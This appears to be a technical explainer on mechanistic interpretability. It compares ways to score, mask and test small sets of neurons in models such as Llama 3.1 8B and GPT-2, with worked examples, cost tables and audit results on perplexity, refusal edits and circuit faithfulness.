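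The gated MLP needs one more correction, because each neuron multiplies two readings together. The neuron with a gate reading of 3 and a second reading of −2 has an activation of about −5.7. With SiLU's multiplier frozen at 0.953, this activation is $0.953 \times 3 \times (-2)$. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives −5.7 for both readings, so the total is −11.4, twice the neuron's activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Without this half rule, every gated layer on a path would double the credit passing through it.

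Arora and colleagues use the frozen network only to score neurons, and they test the chosen neurons in the original model. But freezing still hides some effects. The attention pattern is one of the things held constant, so RelP scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which earlier word attention draws on.

For 300 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, with zero as the replacement value, the costs compare as follows:

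| Score | Forward runs | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0 | 0 |
| Average activation | 300 | 0 |
| Activation difference (300 pairs) | 600 | 0 |
| One-at-a-time ablation | 138 million | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 300 | 300 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| RelP | 300 | 300 |

On their grammar tasks, Arora and colleagues found that RelP's lists of neurons preserved more of the model's behaviour than IG's lists of the same size. They also compared the methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. It measures how far the selected part's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08, two versions of IG averaged 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection averaged 0.74. The simplest gradient score, activation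 difference times gradient, also averaged 0.08, so it did as well as RelP on these larger components.

### Where to cut the list

To turn a ranking into a mask, the researcher chooses a cutoff. One rule keeps the top $k$ neurons. Arora and colleagues use this rule for the grammar tasks and test many values of $k$ to show how the behaviour recovers as $k$ grows. The other rule keeps every neuron whose score passes a threshold. For their questions about state capitals, they keep each neuron whose RelP score is at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits on the prompt.

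A top-$k$ rule gives every prompt a list of the same length, whether the answer depends on ten neurons or ten thousand. A threshold lets the length vary, but it can leave the list almost empty when many neurons each support a behaviour weakly. Short lists work best when a few scores are much higher than the rest. Arora and colleagues found that the scores of MLP neurons have more extreme outliers than those of the MLP's output numbers, which helps to explain why circuits made of neurons are much smaller than circuits made of output numbers.

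Some neurons lower the logit of the right answer, and a rule that keeps the neurons with the highest signed scores drops all of them. The 0.5% threshold has this effect, since only a positive score can reach it. A mask without these neurons may produce a larger logit difference than the full model, which looks like success but misrepresents how the model works.

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) select neurons from both ends of the ranking. They compute integrated gradients (IG) scores on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the right option relative to the three wrong ones. They ask each question three times with the options shuffled and add the scores, to reduce the credit neurons get for lucky guesses. They label the $K$ neurons with the highest totals "good" and the $K$ with the lowest "bad". To improve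 performance, they double the activations of the good neurons and set those of the bad ones to zero. To impair it, they do the reverse.

Their method also discards any neuron that is among the strongest supporters on one question and the strongest opponents on another. This gives a cleaner list, but it excludes neurons whose role depends on the question, and those neurons may contribute much to the model's answers. They also score neurons on only five examples per task, so a single unusual question could determine whether a neuron is discarded.

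### Two neurons with the same signal

Even exact ablation scores can be badly misleading when neurons back each other up. Suppose neurons P and Q each have an activation of 1 and send the same signal to a later layer, which uses the signal only up to a total of 1:

$$F = 4 \times \min(P + Q,\ 1)$$

$F$ is 4 when both neurons work. Ablating either P or Q alone leaves $F$ at 4, because the other neuron's signal remains. Both neurons therefore score zero and rank at the bottom. A mask built from that ranking removes both, and $F$ falls to 0.

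The missing quantity is the effect of the pair beyond the effects of its members. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines it as follows, where $\delta$ is the drop in output when the researcher ablates the neurons in the subscript:

$$I_{\{P,Q\}} = \delta_{\{P,Q\}} - \delta_P - \delta_Q$$

Here the interaction is $4 - 0 - 0 = 4$, which accounts for the entire behaviour. The opposite error occurs when the later layer needs both signals. Ablating either neuron, or both, then reduces the behaviour by 4, so the interaction is $4 - 4 - 4 = -4$ and the separate scores add up to twice the behaviour.

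Running the test in reverse helps with redundancy. The researcher starts from a run on a corrupted prompt and restores one component to its normal value, instead of damaging a working run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two components joined by either an OR gate or an AND gate. In the OR case, which resembles P and Q, restoring either component brings the behaviour back, so the reverse test finds both. In the AND case, restoring one component achieves nothing, but the usual damage test finds both. A researcher who doesn't know which case applies needs to run both tests.

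Some gradient scores also do better than ablation on this example. The ordinary gradient is zero, because $P + Q$ is already past the ceiling. But IG gives each neuron a score of about 2 if it moves P and Q from 0 to 1 together, because the total stays below the ceiling for half the path. RelP freezes the ratio of output to input at one half and also gives each neuron 2. Both methods divide the credit sensibly, although no single ablation would produce these scores. IG loses this advantage if P and Q are in different layers and the path changes only one layer at a time.

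Importance scores can miss a backup neuron that has an activation of 0 while the main neuron works and switches on only when the main neuron is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit to any score based only on its activation, its gradient and its own ablation effect in the intact network. The paper proposes ablating the main neurons first, then scoring the rest again to find units whose effect has grown. This requires a good guess at the main neurons. Without one, testing all pairs in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 10<sup>11</sup> runs for a single prompt, or 33 years at 100 runs a second.

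*FlyHack* (2026) measured how far exact single-unit scores can fall short in a much smaller network, a model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the real fly's neurons. The study scored the model's 604 connections instead of its neurons. It measured the true effect of ablating each connection, kept the top $k$, set all others to zero and checked whether the model still judged the direction of moving stripes correctly. With this ranking, the model needed a median of 320 connections, more than half of the network. Ranking by IG also required 320, and ranking by a gradient score that takes less compute required all 604.

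They found much shorter lists when they replaced the dropped connections with averages taken over the same stimulus. A greedy search, which adds connections step by step, then succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Yet only 3 of those 16 lists contained any path from the model's light sensors to its output. The replacement values carried information about the stimulus and the network used it to answer, so the short lists were a sign that the test had leaked.

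### An audit of seven scores

Researchers rarely check whether a score ranks units in the right order before relying on it. Eswar and colleagues tested seven scores in five models by zeroing whole rows of the weight matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 rows in its attention and MLP layers. Two thirds of them belong to MLP neurons, which have two rows each, and the rest produce attention's queries, keys and values or the outputs of the attention and MLP layers.

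They computed the scores on 128 short passages of Wikipedia text, pooled all of a model's rows into one ranking, and zeroed either the bottom or the top rows, in steps from 5% to 90%. If the ranking is right, zeroing the bottom rows should do little harm and zeroing the top rows should do a lot. They measured harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are zeroed.

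Three of the seven scores are a random number, weight magnitude and average activation. Wanda, a score from the pruning literature, multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and sums the results across the row. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backward through the network in one pass, using rules related to those in RelP. Integrated gradients (IG) uses 16 steps starting from zero. Consensus-2 averages a row's positions in the LRP and IG rankings.

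They also tested stability, the usual cheap check on a score. They ranked the rows using 8 passages and again using all 128, and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at 30%:

| Score | Agreement, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
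| Weight magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Average activation produced almost the same ranking from 8 passages as from 128, but the rows it ranked lowest were indispensable. Removing them gave Llama a perplexity of 140,000, which is worse than giving equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Wanda's rankings were even more stable, but removing the rows it ranked lowest did more damage, and its results got worse with more data. LRP's rankings were the least stable, but its results were far better than those of the other two methods. A ranking can be stable and still wrong because typical activation sizes and weights barely change from one passage to the next,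 whether or not they reflect importance.

IG's perplexity of 98 is good only by comparison, since it is nine times the normal value. The model's average accuracy on eight standard tests also fell from 67% to 38%, not far above the roughly 30% that a broken model gets. At 10% of rows, IG's perplexity was 18 and accuracy was 58%. Even the better importance scores therefore identify only a modest number of rows that the model can nearly do without.

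Every figure in the right-hand column describes a model that no longer works, so LRP's 8.3 million does not show that LRP finds important rows six times better than IG. Eswar and colleagues judge each score mainly by the gap between the two perplexity columns, and on that measure average activation looks fairly good, with a gap of about 791,000. The damage from the lowest-ranked rows is more informative.

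The pattern held in all five models at 30%:

| Model | Intact | Average activation | LRP | IG | Consensus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.5 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 65,913 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.0 | 188 million | 514 | 135 | 141 |

Gemma 3 12B is an exception at smaller mask sizes. Zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest average activation left its perplexity at 19.0, while zeroing the 10% that IG ranked lowest raised it to 57. Gemma apparently has many nearly inactive rows, which average activation identifies well. The ranking fails once the mask extends beyond those rows, and zeroing the lowest 20% raised perplexity into the trillions.

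#### Which layers, or which rows?

A score could do well simply by taking rows from the right layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues counted the rows each method's 30% mask removed from each layer, then removed the same number from each layer at random. For IG, random removal gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 98 for IG's own rows, so IG's choice of rows within each layer matters. For LRP, random removal gave 459, which is better than the 830 from LRP's own rows. The pattern was the same on Qwen3 8B, where random removal gave 3,239 compared with 229 for IG's rows, and 649 compared with 724 for LRP's.

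Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with Consensus-2's 66 and conclude that the choice of layers does not explain its success. That is fair for Consensus-2, but judged against the same controls, LRP alone ranked the expendable rows within a layer no better than chance.

Random rows drawn from the whole model gave a perplexity of 762,286, while random rows drawn in IG's or LRP's layer proportions gave 1,301 and 459 respectively. This suggests that most of the improvement over random selection comes from choosing how many rows to take from each layer. It may also explain why average activation does poorly. That ranking pools rows whose outputs have very different natural sizes, so a row that typically outputs 0.01 in one layer could matter more than a row that outputs 1 in another, but a raw average will always rank it lower. Average activation might do better if researchers compared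 neurons only within a layer, as many neuron masks do, but the audit did not include that test.

Zeroing only the rows that both LRP and IG placed in their bottom 30% worked better than using either score alone, raising the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B only from 10.6 to 10.7. Part of the improvement comes from zeroing fewer rows than a full 30% mask does. When the scores were computed on general web pages instead of Wikipedia, perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled to 206 with the IG mask and fell slightly to 732 with the LRP mask.

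#### Two methods, two sets of rows

In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tested whether the scores can find rows tied to one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They used chat models and matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on five topics: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. They measured the output as the average logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of words that open a compliant reply, such as "Sure". They scored every row by how much more it pushed toward compliance on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text. Then they zeroed the highest-scoring rows, in most cases between 0.5% and 10% of all rows.

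In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing rows with LRP, IG or Consensus-2 raised refusals of hateful requests from 49% to between 82% and 85%, and the model refused no more than 2% of the matched harmless requests. Choosing rows by average activation lowered refusals of hateful requests to 12%.

This time LRP passed the layer-matched control. The rows it selected produced refusals on 81% of hateful requests, while three random masks with the same number of rows in each layer averaged 27%. On medical requests, the rates were 77% and 0.3%. Eswar and colleagues ran this control only for LRP and only in this model.

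The edits were less precise than the main results suggest. The refusal rate on a separate set of harmless requests that sound harmful rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 51% before the edits, and the hate and crime masks lowered it by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medicine and law, the LRP masks had to zero 10% of the rows, and the model then solved none of the mathematics problems.

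LRP and IG achieved their results with largely different rows. Across all four chat models and all five topics, the rows in both methods' top 1% made up only 3–6% of the two lists combined, though this is more than the roughly 0.5% expected by chance. No score was best everywhere. IG produced more refusals on nine of ten model-and-topic combinations in the two smallest Llama models, and the methods were about even in the two larger models.

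Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can install refusal, and they do not claim that theirs are necessary. Zeroing their rows made refusal more common, so those rows had been helping the model comply rather than carrying out refusal.

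## Learning a mask by optimisation

A ranking scores neurons one at a time, so the researcher learns how well the top neurons work together only after choosing them. Alternatively, the researcher can train the mask as a whole. They freeze the model's weights, give each neuron one adjustable number, and use gradient descent, the procedure that trained the model, to search for a small set of neurons that preserves the behaviour.

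### The objective and one training step

During training, researchers relax the mask so that each value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Neuron $j$ gets a number $\theta_j$ of any size, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into that range:

$$m_j = \sigma(\theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_j}}$$

The neuron then outputs $h'_j$, the usual blend of its activation and its replacement value. If $M(x)$ and $M_m(x)$ are the predictions of the full and masked networks on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are, a typical objective is

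$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_m(x), M(x))\big] + \beta \sum_j m_j$$

The first term is small when the masked network behaves like the full one. The second adds a penalty of up to $\beta$ for each neuron, which pushes its mask value towards zero unless dropping the neuron would raise the first term by more than the penalty. Without the penalty, keeping every neuron would be a perfect solution. With a larger $\beta$, the mask keeps fewer neurons and the masked network matches the full one less closely.

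In each training step, the researcher runs the full model and the masked network on the same batch of prompts and computes $J$. One backward pass gives the gradient for every $\theta_j$, and the optimiser moves each $\theta_j$ slightly in the direction that lowers $J$. For a single prompt and token, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_j} = \left[(h_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h'_j} + \beta\right] m_j (1 - m_j)$$

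The first product in the brackets is the gradient score from the previous section, with prediction error in place of the logit difference. But here the backward pass goes through the masked network, so the score depends on which other neurons the mask is currently weakening, and training recomputes it at every step.

Suppose that in the four-neuron layer every $\theta_j$ starts at 0, the replacement value is zero, $\beta$ and the learning rate are both 1, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared gap between the logit differences of the masked and full networks. All four neurons start at half strength, so the masked network has a logit difference of 2.0, compared with 4.0 for the full network.

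| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the full network | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Mask value before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slope of the error term | −6.0 | −1.6 | −8.0 | −0.4 |
| Slope with the penalty added | −5.0 | −0.6 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Change in $\theta_j$ | 1.25 | 0.15 | 1.75 | −0.15 |
| Mask value after the step | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The masked logit difference is now 3.13. B's mask value rose in the first step but starts to fall in the next, because A and C now supply most of the missing logit difference and B no longer reduces the error by enough to outweigh the penalty on its mask value. If training continues, the mask values of A and C approach 1 and those of B and D approach 0.

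### Rounding to zeros and ones

A mask value of 0.05 still lets 5% of a neuron's signal through, and later layers may amplify it. Rounding the value to zero could then damage a network that seemed to be working well. Researchers use two main techniques to avoid this damage.

The straight-through estimator rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 in every forward pass. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass ignores it and uses the slope of the sigmoid, which makes the gradients approximate.

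The hard concrete distribution adds randomness instead. At each step the method draws a number $s$ between 0 and 1, with $\theta_j$ controlling whether high or low draws are more likely, and then stretches and clips it:

$$m_j = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

Draws below about 0.083 become exactly 0, and draws above about 0.917 become exactly 1. The penalty can then be the expected number of neurons with nonzero values. This count penalises two neurons at 0.5 more than one neuron at 1, whereas a plain sum of the values would penalise them equally.

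Some mask values usually still lie between 0 and 1 when training ends, so the researcher needs a cutoff for rounding them. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) take the average mask value as the share of units to keep and search for the cutoff that keeps exactly that share, usually between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) search for the number of units that just reaches a target error on the task. They report that this number sometimes differs substantially from the number training arrived at. The rounded network's probabilities are also often badly calibrated, so they fit a final scale and shift to its logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

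### Differentiable masking and the hindsight problem

The approach goes back to differentiable masking, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues developed in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) to find which input words a model had relied on. Their masks covered input tokens and hidden states, and a 2021 follow-up applied the idea to individual neurons. The 2020 method searches for the fewest tokens that keep the prediction within a set distance of the original. The optimiser adjusts the weight on that limit during training, so the researcher chooses how much error to accept instead of guessing a value for $\beta$. The method learns the replacement value along with the mask.

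They checked how close training gets to the best possible mask, using a small sentiment classifier and sentences on which they could search exhaustively. Their trained masks matched the optimum on 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for an older technique for training through random choices. A trained mask is therefore usually a good approximation to the smallest set, but often not the smallest.

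De Cao and colleagues also raised a more basic problem with the objective, which they call hindsight bias. A researcher may be able to drop an input without changing the answer even though the model used that input. Suppose a model has to predict whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For a sequence with more 8s, a mask that keeps a single 8 and drops every other digit preserves the answer, so it scores very well on the objective. But the model cannot have answered correctly on thousands of sequences by using only one digit from each.

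To address this, they trained a small classifier to predict the mask from the model's hidden states, so it can drop a token only if those states already contain enough information to tell that the token is irrelevant. On the counting task, where the correct attribution is known, this method recovered it almost exactly, while exhaustive search did not. Gao et al. and Bhaskar et al. optimise the mask values directly, so hindsight bias remains a risk for their circuits.

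### A separate mask for each way of asking

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used trained masks to study whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each type of question. For example, the fact that Paris is the capital of France can be tested with an open question, a multiple-choice question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence or a true-or-false statement. For each pair of a fact and a question type, they searched for MLP neurons and attention heads that support only that pair. They used the chat versions of OLMo 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion).

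Their mask works in the opposite direction to the one above. It marks a small set of components to remove, and the rest of the network runs normally. The loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{nec}} + L_{\text{suff}} + L_{\text{spec}} + \beta\, L_{\text{spar}}$$

The necessity term is the squared distance between the probability of the right answer after the selected components are removed and the chance level, which is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for questions with four options and 0.5 for questions with two. The sufficiency term uses a prompt in which placeholder characters replace "France". The selected components are restored to their activations on the original prompt, and the term measures how far the probability of "Paris" then is from its original value. The specificity term penalises any effect on other facts in the same question type, or on the same fact in other question types.

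A mask optimised only for necessity could lower the right answer to a four-option question to 0.25 by breaking the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, leaving the other 0.75 spread over meaningless tokens. Elhelo and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the total probability of the wrong options up to 0.75. The ablated model should then still answer with one of the options, but without favouring the right one.

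The sparsity term has separate penalties for attention heads and neurons:

$$L_{\text{spar}} = \frac{\text{heads selected}}{\text{all heads}} + \frac{\text{neurons selected}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

These models have roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads, so selecting one head adds as much to the penalty as selecting about a hundred neurons. A single penalty on the total number of heads and neurons selected would penalise a head, which outputs a whole vector, only as much as one neuron.

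Each mask was trained for 2,500 steps, with straight-through rounding at 0.5. On facts about official languages in OLMo 2 7B, zeroing the selected components cut accuracy on the target pair by 29% to 89%, depending on the question type, and changed accuracy on other facts and question types by at most 8%. Restoring them in the corrupted prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. All these tests used wordings that were not in the masks' training data.

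Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts at least partly by question type. In their main experiment, they did not allow masks for the same fact to share components. When they removed that rule, the neurons common to two masks still made up only about 5% of the two sets combined, compared with an expected 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

The held-out tests show that the masks do not merely fit particular wordings. They are weaker evidence about how the model is organised, because the loss rewards sets that affect one question type and spare the rest, and the experiment shows only that such sets exist. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how many other sets would support the same pair. Without that number, some of the difference between two masks might also appear between two masks for the same question type. The ablations also do not remove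 the facts entirely. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, they lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly but by only 12–30% when it reasoned step by step first.

Training the masks for one fact took about 10 hours, with two facts sharing a GPU. The 437 facts in the three main models took about 2,200 GPU hours.

### Training the model to be sparse first

Gao and colleagues changed the model as well as the mask. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

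They then trained masks for 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The units in these masks include MLP neurons, attention channels and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. Each task has one mask, which applies to every prompt and token, and each dropped unit is fixed at its average value over the training text. The masks use a step function in the forward pass and a smooth substitute for its slope in the backward pass.

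At the same task error, circuits from the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models of similar overall ability. Trained masks also gave far smaller circuits than ranking by gradient attribution. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One MLP neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the quote type to the end of the string.

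Good results depended on extensive tuning. Gao and colleagues ran the mask training 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task, and the early attempts were generally poor. The trained masks still contained some units with negligible effect, which the researchers removed by hand. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

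The larger obstacle is scale. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. As a partial alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, learned translations between their activations, and steered the ordinary model by editing the sparse one. They tried this on two tasks and describe the results as preliminary.

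### Masks on learned features and connections

Trained masks also work on SAE features. In Gemma 9B, researchers placed SAEs at four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and trained a separate mask over their features at each token position. One circuit with fewer than 20 features reached 95% faithfulness, meaning it kept 95% of the full model's performance on the task. On every task they tried, trained masks preserved more of the behaviour with fewer features than ranking by integrated gradients did.

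The list is this short partly because of the choice of unit. A feature of the residual stream can summarise the work of all the earlier layers, so the circuit identifies information the model needs at four checkpoints but not the neurons that computed it.

Bhaskar and colleagues masked the connections between attention heads and MLP layers, replacing the activation carried by each dropped connection with the one from a counterfactual prompt. They compared their method with a fast gradient ranking and with a greedy search that tests connections one by one, using GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. All three methods kept 3.4% of the connections and used 400 examples. A lower distance is better, and choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69.

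| Method | Distance from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking | 3.66 | 43 seconds |
| Greedy search | 0.88 | 11.3 hours |
| Trained mask | 0.22 | 49 minutes |

The advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, including a version of this one with a single sentence template. Training a mask can be faster than computing a ranking. With 100,000 examples, the ranking took 3.4 hours and did no better, while training took 51 minutes because its number of steps was fixed.

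The compute needed to learn a mask grows quickly with scale. In CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight coding model from Meta, Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks for evaluating logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million connections answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt also included three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 connections scored 87%, compared with 89%. Each mask took 32 high-end GPUs about 35 hours. These circuits treat each MLP layer as one unit, so they don't show which neurons inside it matter.

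### When training beats ranking, and when it misleads

The main advantage of training a mask is that it evaluates neurons in combination. One-at-a-time ablation would drop both of the mutually redundant neurons from the previous section. Training can keep one of them, because the error starts to rise once the penalty has weakened both. Which one it keeps may depend on the random starting point, and the finished mask does not show that the other exists.

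Results are mixed on how much a learned mask varies with its random start. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starts on each of three tasks and got nearly identical faithfulness every time, but most pairs of runs shared only 50–70% of the connections found in either circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports highly consistent masks across five starts on the Mary and John task in Llama 3.2 1B.

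Rankings can also be unstable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a leading ranking method based on integrated gradients returns different circuits when the researcher draws new examples or rephrases the prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the names in the sentences changed the circuits that a simpler gradient ranking found. Instability is therefore a weak reason to prefer ranking over learning a mask, although it means that several sets may work equally well.

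More seriously, the optimiser may find neurons that produce the right output in a way the full model does not. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post from February 2026, gives the clearest evidence. Its author replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues on English sentences, then trained a mask on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. A circuit of about 30 units got more than 95% of these right, while the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10. No model would have learned the nonsense rule from ordinary text, so training the mask must have combined parts that normally do other things.

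In the same experiments, units also changed roles. One unit had positive activations on male names in the full model and negative activations on female names in the masked model. An attention head that focuses on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all tokens in the masked model. The circuit still worked, but only because the kept units happened to have activations near zero on every other word.

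The author also trained 100 masks on sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the right pronoun matches the first person. A circuit can get these right by using the first name, or by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Many of the 77 masks that reached the target error scored close to zero on the same-gender sentences, as a circuit that used the second name would.

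Part of the problem is that Gao and colleagues' objective rewards the right answer on the task, so a mask can succeed at something the full model does not do. Rewarding agreement with the full model would rule out the nonsense circuit, but not the pronoun shortcut, because both routes give the same answer on every training sentence. Telling the routes apart requires sentences on which they give different answers.

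The value that replaces a dropped unit also matters. The author set dropped units to zero because this gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 units for the simple pronoun task. Dropping units also shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling step amplifies the few contributions that remain. Fixing the rescaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. It also improved their results on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worsened them in the smaller one.

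A reply to *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* traces the problem to the optimiser's freedom to choose exactly which units to ablate, which lets it remove important units whose effects cancel out. The reply recommends ablating random or deliberately harmful subsets of the dropped units during training, so that a mask succeeds only if the kept units work whichever of the others are ablated.

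## Testing whether the kept neurons are enough

Researchers have to test a list of neurons on prompts they didn't use to choose it, whether the list came from a ranking or from training. They usually run the original model with the dropped neurons ablated and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $m$ be the logit difference averaged over the test prompts. The researcher measures it four times: in the full model, $m(M)$; with only the kept neurons $C$ working normally, $m(C)$; with only the other neurons working normally, $m(\bar C)$; and with every neuron ablated, $m(\varnothing)$. Then

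$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the kept neurons and 1.1 with only the rest. Subtracting the 0.2 baseline from each value gives a faithfulness of 3.4/3.8 = 0.89 and a completeness of 0.9/3.8 = 0.24. An ideal mask would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The kept neurons preserve most of the behaviour, but the dropped ones can produce about a quarter of it on their own.

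Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ matters when the ablated network still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. If the logit difference were 4.0 in the full network and 2.0 with everything ablated, a mask that preserved 2.8 would look 70% faithful when 2.8 is divided by 4.0. But it would have recovered only 0.8 of the 2.0 that the neurons contribute, or 40%.

If each neuron added a fixed amount to the logit difference, the two scores would sum to 1. In the example they sum to 1.13, so the two groups of neurons partly duplicate each other. The extreme case is a redundant pair like P and Q, which each scored zero when ablated one at a time. A mask that keeps P and drops Q has a faithfulness of 1, because P alone preserves the behaviour, and a completeness of 1, because Q alone does too. A sum below 1 suggests that some neurons inside the mask work only together with neurons outside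 it.

The mask that keeps only P would have passed a test of faithfulness alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out the circuit for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, ran into this problem with attention heads. Its circuit's logit difference was within 0.46, or 13%, of the full model's 3.56. But when the researchers knocked out the main heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads copied it instead. They therefore added completeness and minimality as criteria.

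Their version of completeness is stricter than the ratio above. It requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike even after researchers remove the same components from both. If the mask keeps only P, removing P leaves a logit difference of 0 in the circuit and 4 in the full model, so the mask fails. There are too many possible removals to test them all, so researchers try random ones.

Minimality requires every member of the set to contribute. If a mask keeps both P and Q, removing only one of them at a time would make both look useless. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore allows the researcher to remove other members first. With Q already gone, removing P lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so P counts as contributing. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), some researchers use "minimality" more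 loosely, as another name for sparsity.

### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

The strongest evidence that a small set of MLP neurons can be enough comes from the grammar experiment by Arora and colleagues. They used a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), whose creators considered neurons difficult to interpret and built their circuits from SAE features instead. The model reads the start of a sentence and has to prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject. There are four templates:

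| Template | Example | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Arora and colleagues scored neurons in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 sentence pairs per template, fixed all but the top $k$ neurons at their average values, and tested on 40 held-out pairs. The results below are averages over the four templates.

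With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of the MLP's output numbers had to be about 100 times larger than neuron circuits.

How neurons compare with SAE features depends on the scoring method. With Integrated Gradients, circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. RelP greatly improved the neuron circuits, slightly improved circuits of MLP features, and did not improve circuits of residual-stream features. With RelP, neurons performed as well as MLP features at the same circuit size.

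The ordering stayed the same when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without the partner sentences, and when they set the dropped neurons to zero instead of to their averages. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits and roughly matched SAE features. Making the SAE four times wider hardly changed the size of the feature circuits.

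#### What the 200 units are

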